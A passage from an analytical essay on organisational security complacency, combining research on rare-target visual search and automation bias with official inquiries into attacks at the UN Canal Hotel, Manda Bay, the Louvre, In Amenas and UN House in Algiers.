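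where p is the share of bags that contain a target. If both errors cost the same, the right side is 1 when half the bags contain a target and 99 when one bag in a hundred does. Demanding stronger evidence for a rare target is therefore sensible for someone who just wants to make few mistakes. A missed bomb, however, costs far more than a needless search. If it costs a thousand times more, the right side at 1% falls to about 0.1, and the screener should stop a bag even on evidence that a harmless bag is ten times likelier to produce.

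If this explanation is right, the shift should reverse when targets are very common. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the abstract of an experiment in which this happened. Searchers made more false alarms when 98% of the simulated bags contained a target.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff proposed instead that people often notice the rare target, but only after pressing the key for "absent". Twenty young adults searched 1,400 displays for tools, and half could press another key to reverse their previous answer. The researchers warned everyone that tools would be rare and told them to resist answering "absent" automatically. When tools were rare, people without the correction key still missed three times as many, while misses did not rise significantly among those who had it.

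| Experiment | Share of displays with a target | Share of targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 50% / 1% | 7% / 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no correction | 50% / 10% / 2% | 10% / 19% / 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, correction allowed | 50% / 10% / 2% | 4% / 10% / 10% |

Peltier and Becker (2017) report in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that they and other researchers could not replicate this hopeful result, and that one of the two original researchers later published a paper reporting the low-prevalence effect. In experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, letting participants correct their last answer also did not eliminate the effect.

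The figures for the group without the key also fit a shifted threshold. Signal detection theory measures how well people tell targets from other objects by

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. At all three frequencies, the group's average rates give a d′ of about 3.7, even though misses tripled. The participants could apparently tell a hammer from a toy equally well throughout, and simply became less willing to answer "tool". This calculation is rough, because each false-alarm rate rests on fewer than ten mistakes, and a growing number of hasty "absent" answers would look much the same.

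A higher threshold probably explains only part of why people miss rare targets. People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects. Collins and Schmidt (2026) note in *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion* that people sometimes fail to recognise a rare target even when they look straight at it, so looking longer would not prevent every miss. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) compares the low-prevalence effect with an opposite effect, in which people widen a category as examples of it become rare, and examines the role of feedback.

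Trained people can also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found this effect in 125 new American screeners. The evidence from medicine is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 study of radiologists that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a later study in which readers of mammograms missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers when many of the images showed cancer. The later study is more relevant to working conditions because it included ordinary clinical work.

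Researchers have tried many ways to reduce missed targets. Peltier and Becker describe a team that tested seven changes to the task, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. The only change that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had answered correctly. Such a burst also helped the new airport screeners. Another team falsely told people they had missed targets, and those people then found more. Both methods also raised false alarms, so they seem to have made people more willing to report a target without making them better at telling a weapon from a harmless object. This may still be worthwhile at an airport, because extra searches do much less harm than a missed bomb.

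In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), unequal monetary rewards improved the detection of rare targets, though target frequency had more influence than reward. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* (2021), novices learned to recognise 14 categories of harmless item so that anything else would stand out, and they could then search simulated bags effectively. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

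Employers might also find better searchers by giving applicants a short test. Peltier and Becker had 141 students look for a T among 24 similar shapes. The average score, hits minus false alarms, fell from 56% when half the displays contained a T to 40% when a tenth did. Five measures, including visual memory, sustained attention and performance when Ts were common, accounted for more than half of the differences between students when Ts were rare. These results come from students, though, not professional screeners.

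An airport can change nearly all of these conditions. It decides how often screeners see test images, whether they hear about their misses, how fast the queue moves and who gets the job. It also decides, in effect, what consequences a false alarm has for the screener. If supervisors complain about delays and nobody learns of a missed knife, screeners have good reason to raise their threshold for flagging a bag, regardless of the instructions posted on the wall.

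The experiments explain much less about the decision to leave a site without a checkpoint. Screeners learn how rare a target is from hundreds of images, whereas a board forms its belief from reports, budgets and other people's assurances. In the laboratory, a computer also places the targets at random, but a real smuggler who knows what screeners seldom see can choose to carry it.

### Machines that are usually right

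Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments on how closely people check the machines they rely on. They concluded that people neglect to monitor automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts did this as well as novices, and simple practice did not stop it. They also described automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because a decision aid did not report it, or follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. It affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it.

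The emphasis on competing tasks partly answers Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint that "complacency" is only a label, because an investigator can count the tasks an operator had to do at once. It also moves some of the responsibility to whoever assigned those tasks.

People can also trust a machine too little. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter on aviation security research, reports a comparison of three automated systems that look for explosives in cabin baggage and leave the screener to resolve each alarm on the screen. Even well-trained screeners struggle to recognise bare explosives, because they lack wires and a detonator and often look like a harmless organic mass. A highly reliable system improved detection when screeners did badly without help. Their compliance with the alarms depended on the probability that a flagged bag contained a target. CASRA recommends clear instructions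 for screeners wherever that probability is below 50%.

At a real checkpoint, the share of alarms that are correct will nearly always be below 50%, because so few bags contain explosives. Suppose, for illustration, that a system catches 90% of explosives and gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless bags. In a trial where half the bags contain explosives, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only one bag in a thousand contains explosives, which is still far more than any airport would expect, the system flags 900 bags with explosives and 99,900 without in every million, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. A screener who learned to trust the alarms in the trial will soon learn to distrust the same system's alarms at work.

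The bags without an alarm present the opposite problem. The system clears 899,200 of them, and 100 of these contain explosives, or about one in 9,000. A screener who stops looking at cleared bags will be right almost every time and will almost never experience anything that suggests otherwise. Whether this is complacency depends on how much time second looks would take. Fleck and Mitroff give three to five seconds as the average inspection time at airports. At four seconds a bag, checking every cleared bag again would take about 1,000 hours, or only 10 hours for each explosive found, if the screeners caught them all. If only one in ten million of all bags contained explosives, it would take about 100,000 hours to find each one. The amount of human checking that is worthwhile therefore depends on the threat estimate, just as the value of a fence does, and an airport that gets the estimate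 wrong will set the wrong norm for its screeners.

The same difficulty may affect people who check the output of AI systems. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding, AI tools for reading medical images have been less effective in practice than theory predicts. The researchers proposed to test whether low prevalence is partly responsible. This hypothesis is plausible because a doctor who checks an AI's negative result on a mammogram is still searching for a cancer that is rarely there, and also knows that a usually reliable system has found none.

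Laboratory results on automation apply fairly directly to the person at the screen, but experiments on single operators cannot show what managers do after they buy the machine. A manager may cut the number of screeners because the machine is good, or give the remaining ones more to do, which creates the conditions in which Parasuraman and Manzey found that monitoring suffers. Unlike the operator, the airport can test the machine by sending test items through it, as investigators do in covert tests of working checkpoints. It has to do this to learn how many explosives the machine misses, because a missed explosive leaves no record unless someone finds it later.

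## Official inquiries: sites assumed not to be targets

Official inquiries can use documents and witnesses to reconstruct how an organisation came to leave a site unguarded over years of meetings, inherited files and staff changes, a history that laboratory experiments cannot reproduce. Hindsight can bias their findings, and Perrow's objection to accident inquiries applies to them too. Even so, inquiries into attacks on a United Nations headquarters, an American airfield and a museum recorded enough of what people knew beforehand to apply the four conditions for complacency.

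### The Canal Hotel, Baghdad

On 19 August 2003 a truck bomb destroyed the UN's offices at the Canal Hotel in Baghdad. It killed 22 people, including Sergio Vieira de Mello, the UN's chief envoy in Iraq, and injured more than 100. António Guterres, the current Secretary-General, called it "the worst terrorist attack in the history of our organization" when he visited the site (UNifeed, *BAGHDAD / GUTERRES CANAL HOTEL COMMEMORATION*, 2025).

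Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, appointed two panels. The first, led by former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, examined the UN's security arrangements and reported in October 2003. The second, led by Gerald Walzer, a former deputy head of the UN refugee agency, looked at who was responsible and reported in March 2004.

UN News' *Panel finds senior officials lax in ensuring UN's safe return to Iraq* (2004) summarises the Walzer panel's findings, which begin with the UN's return to Baghdad months before the bomb. The first humanitarian staff returned on 1 May 2003 without the security assessment mission that UN procedures called for beforehand. The panel concluded that the steering group of senior officials in New York who oversaw the return should have asked searching questions about security. Once the staff were back, nobody carried out a comprehensive, documented review of what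 their headquarters needed.

According to RFE/RL (2003), the Ahtisaari panel concluded that leading officials had ignored warnings of an imminent attack and that the UN had sent its staff to Iraq unprepared for a changed security environment. The Walzer panel explained this inaction by saying that the UN's security coordinator, the official responsible for security in Baghdad, and that official's management team "appeared to be blinded by a conviction" that nobody would attack the UN. The panel inferred this conviction from what they had failed to do.

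The UN had rules that would have forced someone to question the assumption that its Baghdad site was not a target. Scoop's *Panel finds UN security systems dysfunctional* reports that Ahtisaari's panel called the observance of procedures there "sloppy" and non-compliance "commonplace". The panel described the security management system as "dysfunctional" and, according to USINFO (2003), considered the breaches serious enough to require a separate, independent audit. The system had been evaluated many times before, as Annan's spokesman pointed out in the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesman for the Secretary-General*, but nobody had properly assessed the Baghdad hotel itself.

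The clearest example is the response to UN staff's request for blast-resistant window film, which holds broken glass together. The Walzer panel called officials' response "a lethargy that is bordering on gross negligence". It found that they showed no serious intention of buying and installing the film for the entire hotel, although it might have prevented many of the injuries from flying glass.

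The case meets all four conditions. Protection depended on the belief that the UN was not a target, and there were warnings against that belief. An assessment mission was feasible, since the UN's own procedures called for one. Neither panel's published findings describe a recorded decision to accept the danger. The missing assessment is the strongest part of this case because it does not depend on hindsight, as officials should have sent the mission in April whether or not an attack followed.

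#### Was openness a deliberate policy?

Defenders of the mission can reply that it was exposed on purpose. According to a United Nations report on the mission's work, Vieira de Mello had told the Security Council in July that Iraqis must regain control over their country's future as quickly as possible. An organisation with that aim needs to be accessible to Iraqis. It also has good reason to avoid looking like part of the occupying army, and soldiers at the gate would have made that harder.

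The risk formula supports part of this argument. Soldiers make an attack less likely to succeed, but they may also make an attempt more likely. If their presence halved the chance of success and tripled the likelihood of an attempt, the risk would rise by 50%. A manager who sent the soldiers away for that reason would be trying to reduce the threat.

The Ahtisaari panel described UN managers as uneasy with the coalition forces around the hotel. According to RFE/RL, it reported that they had asked for the forces to be removed because they wanted to be neutral. The Walzer panel could not establish whether senior UN staff had asked the Americans to withdraw soldiers and equipment from critical positions, because UN and American military sources gave conflicting accounts. Accepting a risk requires a recorded decision, and a request that investigators could not confirm falls far short of one.

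Openness does not explain the other omissions either. Protective film on the windows would not have kept visitors out, and an open building full of glass needs it more than a closed one does. A security assessment before the return would not have made the UN look like an occupier.

The policy also assumed that armed groups would see the UN as neutral and leave it alone. Dennis McNamara, inspector general of the UN refugee agency, said after the attack that many Iraqis considered UN staff and American soldiers equally unwelcome. In MEED's *UN diplomat says no important role for the UN in Iraq* (2003), he calls the bombing "a shattering end of many illusions" and adds that, for the first time in his experience, the UN had not spoken with those who opposed it. An organisation that relies on its opponents' goodwill needs a way to check that it has it, but McNamara said the UN still did not know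 who its opponents were.

Openness could therefore have been a defensible, accepted risk if someone had written down that the UN might be attacked, that visible guards would do more harm than good, and what the mission would do instead of posting them. But the Walzer panel found a belief that no attack would come.

UN News' *In letter to staff, Annan outlines steps to improve security for UN* (2003) quotes a letter in which Annan admitted "serious shortcomings". After the Walzer report, he announced disciplinary measures and called for some of the officials to resign. A UN panel that followed the 2007 Algiers bombing believed that the organisation had done much to close the gaps exposed in Baghdad.

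### Manda Bay, Kenya

At the American base at Manda Bay, troops lived at Camp Simba, which had barriers, lights, manned towers and a guarded entrance. Their aircraft used Magagoni airfield, about a mile to the south. Until 2016, troops came down from the camp whenever a plane arrived and went back when it left, which suited occasional flights. From 2016, up to eleven aircraft operated from the airfield full-time. The base added towers and hardened guard posts over the next few years, but U.S. Africa Command found that no leader ever required the airfield to be defended on all sides.

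Before dawn on 5 January 2020, two soldiers drove along the runway to clear it of animals so that a plane could take off. Through a thermal scope, they saw al-Shabaab fighters and mistook them for hyenas. The fighters were kneeling in the vegetation ten to twenty metres away, with weapons pointed at the aircraft and the runway. A smaller group fired on Camp Simba to hold the defenders there. The fighters on the airfield met no resistance for nearly twenty minutes and did most of the damage in that time.

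#### A belief with a long paper trail

People commonly believed that Manda Bay was the least likely of the comparable U.S. sites in Africa to be attacked. According to Africa Command's investigating officer, this belief influenced leaders' decisions and the resources they gave the base. Personnel had visited the nearby village, pier and beach for years without trouble, which seemed to confirm the belief.

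Official documents also supported the belief. At a Department of Defense briefing in March 2022, General Townsend said that "years of local threat assessments" had perpetuated the inadequate understanding of the threat. The exhibits to his command's investigation include six assessments of Manda Bay or Kenya from several military and investigative bodies, five of them dated 2019. The assessments are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far each relied on the others. If they all drew on the same sixteen years without an attack, they added little to that record, which was consistent with a yearly chance of attack as high as 17%.

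Frequent changes of staff probably helped the belief to survive. People served at the base for six months or a year, and the investigating officer recommended a long-term intelligence picture to fill the resulting gaps. A new officer who read a file of reassuring assessments and saw colleagues walking to the beach would have little personal experience with which to question the belief.

The base had not kept up the assessments that should have connected the threat to its aircraft. U.S. Army Training and Doctrine Command's *Independent Review of the U.S. Africa Command Army Regulation 15-6 Investigation* (2021) examined the base's defence plan, which required a yearly assessment, at minimum, of which assets were critical, what threatened them, how vulnerable they were and what risk resulted. Evidence from December 2019 showed that nobody had completed these assessments since 2017, although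 the number of aircraft and the volume of threat reporting had both grown. Asked about rehearsing the plan, a senior sergeant responsible for base defence told the reviewers: "Never exercised it. Talked about it."

#### What people could have known

The second review identified eight relevant intelligence reports from before the day of the attack and concluded that they indicated a growing threat. This finding calls for some caution, because the analysts who selected the reports already knew which base al-Shabaab had attacked. One vague report, as Townsend told Baldor, referred to a plan to attack United Nations aircraft. Those who saw it did not realise that it could mean the unmarked contract aircraft at Manda Bay, a link that is much easier to make after the attack.

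Even without interpreting fragmentary information, there were reasons to check whether Manda Bay might be a target. Kenya had been at the U.S. military's second-highest alert level since 2017, meaning that some form of terrorist action against personnel or facilities was likely. After an attack on Baledogle, a military airfield in Somalia, the commander of the air wing responsible for Manda Bay ordered his bases to update their defence plans within fifteen days and rehearse them at least monthly. The aircraft on the airfield were also in plain view.

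Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. The intelligence sergeant of the squadron that ran the base was removed for misconduct about ten days before the attack, and the squadron's commander did not ask for a replacement. The squadron's intelligence staff could not access some critical reports. Other units at the base received one of the warnings but did not pass it on because they did not find it credible. This is close to what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, because the organisation as a whole had more reason for doubt than the officer who was supposed to act on it.

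The organisation met all four conditions. The protection matched the low estimate of the threat, the change of use in 2016 was a reason to revisit that estimate, and the base's plan required a check that nobody made. Neither investigation found a recorded decision to accept the danger to the aircraft.

Leaders at the base did, however, know that the airfield was exposed. They requested a fence around it in November 2017, and their superiors made it a top priority in March 2018 and had funding by April. The design was due in January 2020 and the contract that June. Construction would take another eighteen months, so the fence would have been ready about four years after the request. The organisation was complacent more in how calmly it waited than in failing to see the danger. Townsend wrote that the leaders could have used sandbags, wire and concrete barriers in the meantime.

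In December 2019 the wing commander visited and ordered that a temporary wire fence be built by the end of January. One passage of Africa Command's findings states that the base had bought 35,000 feet of wire that December, but another states that it had bought none by the time of the attack. Engineers were still assessing the site three days after the attack.

#### Two investigations and their differences

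The second investigation reached the same conclusions as the first on most points, including that no single failure caused the losses. Their findings differed mainly on how far complacency explained the losses and which individuals were to blame.

| Question | U.S. Africa Command | U.S. Army Training and Doctrine Command |
|---|---|---|
| How important was complacency? | It affected every echelon for several years | It was one factor, but poor analysis of intelligence mattered more |
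| Were individuals at fault? | Some leaders were inept, but not criminally negligent | Several people were negligent, all of them from the Air Force |
| Was the wing commander at fault? | His oversight was inadequate | He was not negligent |
| Would a wire fence have helped? | It would not have stopped the attackers | An earlier start might have helped to deter them |
| What did the damage cost? | More than $94 million | $71,570,242 |

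Part of the disagreement about blame is legal. Under U.S. military law, a person who fails through ineptitude, rather than wilfulness or negligence, is not guilty of dereliction of duty. The first investigating officer called the base's leaders inept, which condemned their performance but placed it outside that offence. The second review had more evidence and was instructed to examine individual conduct. General Paul Funk, who led it, found that several people's negligence had made the airfield more vulnerable but had not directly caused the deaths. Baldor reports that eight people, from junior airmen to officers below the rank of general, received administrative punishments.

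The wing commander's case shows why a finding about an organisation should not automatically be applied to everyone in it. The first investigation criticised his oversight but acknowledged that he had worked hard to improve the airfield's security. The second gave more weight to his orders after Baledogle and his demand for wire. He had questioned the assumption that the threat was low, but too few people below him acted on his orders in time.

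Funk's review also explains more than the first investigation did. It points to missing analysts, restricted access and unshared reports. These problems suggest specific fixes and help to show why a conscientious commander might have seen no reason to worry. But they do not excuse the missing annual assessments, because a commander did not need secret intelligence to count the aircraft or notice that the airfield had no fence.

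The damage figures differ because the higher one, more than $94 million, was an early estimate based on information from contractors. It consisted of about $84 million for six U.S. aircraft and about $10 million for vehicles, supplies and buildings. A later Africa Command assessment, dated 10 May 2021, which the second review calls more accurate, reduced the total to $71.6 million. The lower figure is therefore the better one to use. Accounts that mention seven destroyed aircraft include a Kenyan one.

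### The Louvre, Paris

On the morning of 19 October 2025, thieves parked a truck with a furniture lift beside the Louvre, rode it up to a first-floor balcony and cut through a window. They left within eight minutes with French crown jewels that the Paris prosecutor valued at €88 million. Laurence des Cars, the museum's director, told the French Senate that the only camera on that part of the outside wall pointed away from the balcony.

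The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, published a report on the museum's management the following month. Its auditors had drafted their criticisms before the theft, so hindsight influenced them less than it did the findings on Baghdad or Manda Bay. The court found that the Louvre had favoured visible and attractive projects, including acquisitions, over the upkeep of its building and technical systems. In 2024 cameras covered only 39% of its rooms. A security audit about ten years earlier had found monitoring inadequate, yet the museum did not expect to complete the resulting works until 2032.

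France's culture ministry opened its own inquiry after the theft. Rachida Dati, the minister, said its first findings showed that the risk of intrusion and theft had been chronically underestimated for more than twenty years.

The court's account suggests a budget choice, and the minister's suggests complacency. Both can be true, because a timetable for security work includes an assumption about the threat, even if nobody states it. If a museum puts off this work for eight years and the chance of a serious break-in is 2% a year, the chance of at least one in that time is about 15%. At 10% a year, it is about 57%. A board that had made this calculation might still have bought paintings first, but it would have known the risk.

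The Louvre fits the four conditions less neatly than the other sites, because the audit had examined its weaknesses. The museum's protection depended on how urgent its managers thought the danger was, and the audit gave them reason to think it urgent. But no one seems to have checked the belief that the weaknesses could safely wait. Re-examining that belief would have taken little effort, as would turning a camera towards the balcony.

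The verdict then depends on the fourth condition. A list of spending priorities shows that managers preferred other projects, but not that anyone with authority considered a break-in through an upper window and agreed to accept that risk until 2032. If the museum's records contain such a decision, with reasons and temporary precautions, the theft followed from an accepted risk, however poor the judgement. If they don't, the delay began as a budget choice and became complacency as the years passed. The second reading fits the official criticisms better, but this verdict is less certain than those on Baghdad and Manda Bay.

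### Creed, repetition and postponement

UN staff at the Canal Hotel believed they were safe because they saw the UN as a neutral body that had come to help. A warning about a particular bomb does little to weaken such a belief, because it does not address the reason for holding it. McNamara's remark about the lack of dialogue does address that reason, since neutrality protects an organisation only if its opponents recognise it. To take the remark seriously, officials would have had to ask which armed groups in Iraq saw the UN as neutral, and how anyone knew.

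At Manda Bay, the assumption of a low threat persisted more through repetition. Each assessment gave the next officer a respectable reason to share his predecessor's belief, even if he had no strong conviction of his own. To test the assumption, a reviewer would have had to trace the reassuring statements back to their sources and check whether any of them accounted for a full-time airfield.

The Louvre's managers could accept every criticism of their security and still change little, because a plan for 2032 seemed to answer it. This makes postponement hard to challenge. Security work was also postponed at the other two sites, in the unfinished effort to obtain window film in Baghdad and the four-year fence project in Kenya. In each case someone had already identified a weakness and proposed a remedy, so another study would have added little. The useful questions were what would protect the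 site until the permanent work was finished, and who had agreed that protection was enough.

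## Official inquiries: protection left to a host or partner

Some of the officials responsible for Manda Bay wrongly believed that Kenya was guarding the airfield. At many organisations' sites, a government, an ally or a business partner has taken on the job, at least on paper, but the organisation still needs to know whether that partner can do it. Investigators examined this question after attacks on an Algerian gas plant, the United Nations offices in Algiers, a British and American base in Afghanistan, and an American mission in Libya.

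### What a relying party can still check

The law sometimes prevents an organisation from protecting itself. The Week's *Tunisia beach attack inquest* reports on the killing of 30 Britons at a Tunisian resort. The coroner saw arming the hotel's guards as the only foreseeable way to have stopped the attack sooner, but called this "unrealistic" because it would have conflicted with Tunisian gun law.

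A gas company may be free to hire guards, but it cannot patrol a border or question suspects. The UN is in a similar position. *Towards a Culture of Security and Accountability* (2008) explains that the UN's security system gives the host country primary responsibility for protecting UN staff and premises. The UN also has no intelligence service, so it depends on what governments are willing to share. The report is by the Independent Panel on Safety and Security of UN Personnel and Premises Worldwide, usually named after its chairman, the diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi.

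An organisation that has to rely on a host can still ask how many soldiers are on duty at night and during holidays, how soon they would arrive, and who would call them. It can also ask when their rules of engagement allow them to open fire, including whether they may do so while attackers are holding hostages. A joint exercise shows whether the answers are true, because people may not discover a dead radio or a locked gate until they try to use it. The organisation can usually build and test a second barrier inside its own fence without anyone's help.

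If soldiers need 40 minutes to reach a plant after an alarm, and attackers need 15 minutes to get from the gate to the living quarters, the workers are unprotected for 25 minutes. The company can detect attackers further out, install doors and safe rooms that hold for another 25 minutes, or ask the army to station troops closer. If it has never found out how long the soldiers take, it does not know how strong the doors need to be.

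### In Amenas, Algeria

The In Amenas gas plant lies in the Sahara near the Libyan border. In 2013 Algeria's state energy company Sonatrach ran it jointly with BP and Norway's Statoil (now Equinor). At dawn on 16 January, heavily armed Islamist militants entered the site, where almost 800 people were working, and took foreign workers hostage. Algerian forces ended the siege after four days by storming the plant. Forty workers died, five of them from Statoil.

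According to NZ Herald, the joint venture was responsible for barriers, access control and unarmed guards inside the site, and the Algerian military for security outside it. The plant was in a military zone close to a gendarmerie camp. The guards had orders to report intruders and not to challenge them, according to a BBC story archived by News Sniffer. The inner layer of defence could therefore do little except alert the army, which would already have failed to stop any large force that reached the site.

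#### Two findings that seem to conflict

Statoil's board appointed a team led by Torgeir Hagen, a former head of Norway's intelligence service, to investigate the attack. Statoil summarised the team's findings in *Publication of the investigation report on the In Amenas terrorist attack* (2013). The team found that neither Statoil nor the joint venture could have prevented the attack, but it also found "reason to question the extent of their reliance on Algerian military protection". The site's own defences could not withstand or delay an attack of this scale, and neither Statoil nor the joint venture had imagined a large armed force reaching the plant.

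Both findings can be true because they concern different parts of the risk. The chance that a raid reaches the workers is the chance that it gets past the army multiplied by the chance that it then gets past the plant's own defences. The joint venture had no control over the first chance. Better gates, alarms and safe rooms might, for example, have cut the second from 90% to 50%. If the army lets through one raid in a hundred, these measures reduce the overall chance from 0.9% to 0.5%, which may not seem worth the money. If it lets through four in ten, they reduce the overall chance from 36% to 20%, a benefit forty times as large. The value of the plant's own defences therefore depended on how reliable the army was, and the companies had planned as if it could not fail.

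The finding that the attack was not preventable favours Statoil, which commissioned the inquiry, so it needs outside support. Hagen's reasoning provides some. Fox News' *Norwegian report questions military security at Algeria gas facility* quotes him as saying that no military or other force can guarantee total protection. The criticism of the companies' reliance on others for protection is more credible, because Statoil had no interest in publishing it. But the investigators did not show that stronger defences would have saved a particular number of lives.

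#### Was the scenario imaginable?

UPI (2013) describes the attack as the first in which jihadists got into a major energy facility and held it. Statoil's investigators only partly accepted the lack of precedent as a reason for not planning for such an attack. In a section on the "failure of imagination", quoted by Sweetcrude Reports, they wrote that the attack "should not have been entirely inconceivable". They described neighbouring Libya as a large ungoverned space and Mali as a safe haven for jihadists. Reuters' *Statoil reveals chronic weak security at Algerian plant before deadly attack* (2013) summarises their findings as multiple missed warning signs and chronic security problems.

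The plant's security plan, updated that same January, listed an attack by extremists as a real risk. This is compatible with the failure of imagination that Statoil's team described, because planners can recognise terrorism as a danger and still assume that the army will deal with it outside the fence.

A specific warning might not have helped. The British inquest heard that the government had intelligence about a plot to kidnap British workers in Algeria but did not pass it on before the siege. *'Unnecessary and unintentional' delay allowed Algerian terrorists to siege oil plant* (Pennink, 2015) reports this as an unintentional delay. Ard argues in *Intelligence Warning in the Corporate Sector* that more accurate intelligence might still not have led to a timely evacuation. Statoil's investigators thought the joint venture would probably not have received the intelligence it needed. This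 strengthens the case for a second barrier, which works whether or not anyone has been warned.

The coroner's criticisms mostly concerned things the companies could have checked for themselves. An account archived in News Sniffer's *In Amenas murders* lists rare security drills, living quarters without armed guards, and risk assessments that obscured the true dangers. It also notes that gendarmes arrived well after the attackers had seized the main compound. Foreign companies may not have been free to post armed guards, but they could have held more drills without the army's permission.

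In Amenas therefore meets the conditions for complacency, but only about the army's reliability. The plant depended on the army for protection, events in Libya and Mali gave reason to question that reliance, and the companies could at least have rehearsed what their own staff would do if the army failed. Cost was one reason the companies did not improve security. Saving money can mean knowingly accepting a risk, but they could not have accepted the risk of a large force inside the plant if they had never imagined one.

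Relying on the army for protection also meant relying on it for the rescue. According to the same account, the coroner held the terrorists responsible for the deaths even though Algerian army bullets had killed hostages during the rescue. A company can ask beforehand how soldiers would handle a siege with hundreds of its workers inside, even though it has no command over a foreign army.

#### What changed at the plant

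Statoil's investigators made 19 recommendations. International Business Times UK reports that the plant gained a security committee, a better perimeter and a closer relationship with the military and gendarmes. Afterwards, only essential workers went to the site. The operators also stopped using a risk assessment method that combined several risks. Combining risks can hide the worst of them. If one danger scores five out of five and four others score one, the average is only 1.8.

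Statoil did not resume ordinary staff rotations until September 2014, after a temporary team had finished and verified these measures that summer. Statoil's *Resuming ordinary operations at In Amenas* (2014) adds that Algeria had introduced further security measures of its own. Checking the equipment and procedures before sending staff back was a clear improvement, but it is weaker evidence about the army, because only an exercise with the soldiers can show how quickly they would come and what they would do.

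### The UN offices in Algiers

On 11 December 2007, a vehicle bomb exploded at Algeria's Constitutional Court in Algiers. Less than half an hour later, a second one destroyed UN House, which the government had provided and most UN agencies in the city shared. The second bomb killed 17 UN staff and injured 40. A policeman on duty, a courier and five neighbours also died.

The UN had good reason to trust Algeria to protect it. The Brahimi panel credited the country with protecting the UN effectively through almost twenty years of violence, including a decade in which more than 100,000 Algerians died. But the threat changed in late 2006. Militants joined al-Qaeda, which regarded the UN as an enemy, and began using suicide bombers in cities. Algeria's record against earlier attackers was weak evidence that it could stop these attacks. In December 2006 the UN's Department of Safety and Security,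 created after the Canal Hotel bombing, wrote that UN staff and buildings in Algeria "should be considered probable targets".

On 11 April 2007, bombs in and around Algiers killed 33 people. Another attempt failed in Hydra, the district where UN House stood. The UN's designated official, who was in charge of its security in Algeria, asked the foreign ministry for more protection. The ministry's protocol office, the only channel through which the UN could discuss security with the government, sent him to the mayor of Hydra about road barriers. He asked the mayor for speed bumps, a one-way street and bollards in front of the building. The police set up checkpoints, but neither the bollards nor the traffic restrictions followed. The Brahimi panel found no record that he pressed for them again.

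#### A rating the host wanted low

The UN rated the danger in each country by numbered security phases, with stricter precautions at higher phases. Algiers had been at Phase I since August 2006. After the April bombings, the UN's local security team kept that rating but took precautions closer to those of Phase II. In September the security adviser recommended raising the rating to Phase II. The team argued about it for an hour, left the rating unchanged and agreed to keep the discussion out of the minutes.

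The designated official told the Brahimi panel that the government constantly pressed for a lower security phase. A second panel, led by the former UN lawyer Ralph Zacklin, investigated individual responsibility. UN News' *Panel on Algiers terrorist bombing cites dysfunctional UN security system* reports that this panel found politics had "seriously compromised" the phase system in Algeria. Zacklin explained that the phases were supposed to govern the UN's operations, but that many host governments took a high phase to mean their country was unsafe.

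The compromise gave staff extra protection without a quarrel that might have lost the UN the host's goodwill. But it also meant that a manager in New York could no longer tell from the official rating how worried the people in Algiers were. In October the UN's own risk assessment rated a terrorist attack, including one by a suicide bomber in a vehicle, as "very likely", while the city remained at Phase I. By leaving the September argument out of the minutes, the team also gave up its best chance of showing that it had knowingly accepted the risk.

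#### Attention elsewhere

Zacklin's panel found that senior security managers were preoccupied with Afghanistan, Iraq, Lebanon, Somalia and Sudan, and that Algeria "was not on the radar screen". Officials in New York told the Brahimi panel that they had seen no reason to consider Algeria more dangerous than Tunisia or Morocco. They believed the government's security strategy had been successful for many years, and in effect relied on that record in place of their own assessment.

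They had plenty of information to test that belief. The adviser in Algiers, who later died in the bombing, regularly reported his concerns. A security official from headquarters visited in November but filed no report. Later that month a senior UN envoy wrote that Algiers was "an accident waiting to happen", and apparently nobody reacted. The Brahimi panel thought headquarters might have attributed the adviser's warnings to inexperience, since this was his first posting.

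The panel criticised headquarters for having no system to trigger action when several warnings about one place coincided. Managers have to give some countries more attention than others, and Iraq and Afghanistan were reasonable priorities in 2007. A system like this would have let them concentrate on those countries without missing the warnings about Algiers.

The host also had other priorities. Algerian police had been on continuous duty from the start of Ramadan in September through local elections in November and a visit by the French president in early December. When he left, they returned to normal leave schedules, and the attack came soon afterwards. The authorities insist that their vigilance remained high. Even so, a host plans its alerts around its own events, and the danger to UN House did not depend on the president's visit.

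#### The responsibility that remains

The Washington Times (2008) quotes the Brahimi panel as saying that the host government's primary responsibility "in no way" removes the UN's own. The panel argued that the UN can expect a host to protect it only to the best of the host's ability, and that the most serious risks often arise in countries that can do little to protect it. As an employer, the UN remains legally and morally responsible for its staff, so its first duty is to understand what the host can and cannot provide.

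The UN could not put bollards in a public street without permission, and an organisation that sees a danger but is not allowed to act on it is not complacent. This is a good defence of the designated official's first requests, but it does not excuse what happened next. Nobody at headquarters approached Algeria's diplomats in New York about the barriers. The UN also looked for a building further from the road, but headquarters rejected several options, and few properties in Algiers could meet the standard those rejections set. By September the search had slackened, and staff were still in the original building.

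On balance, the UN as a whole was complacent, even though its security adviser was not. Its headquarters relied on Algeria's record as host despite repeated reasons to question it. Anyone arriving for work could see that Algeria had not installed the bollards. The Brahimi panel avoided claiming that the bollards would have prevented the attack.

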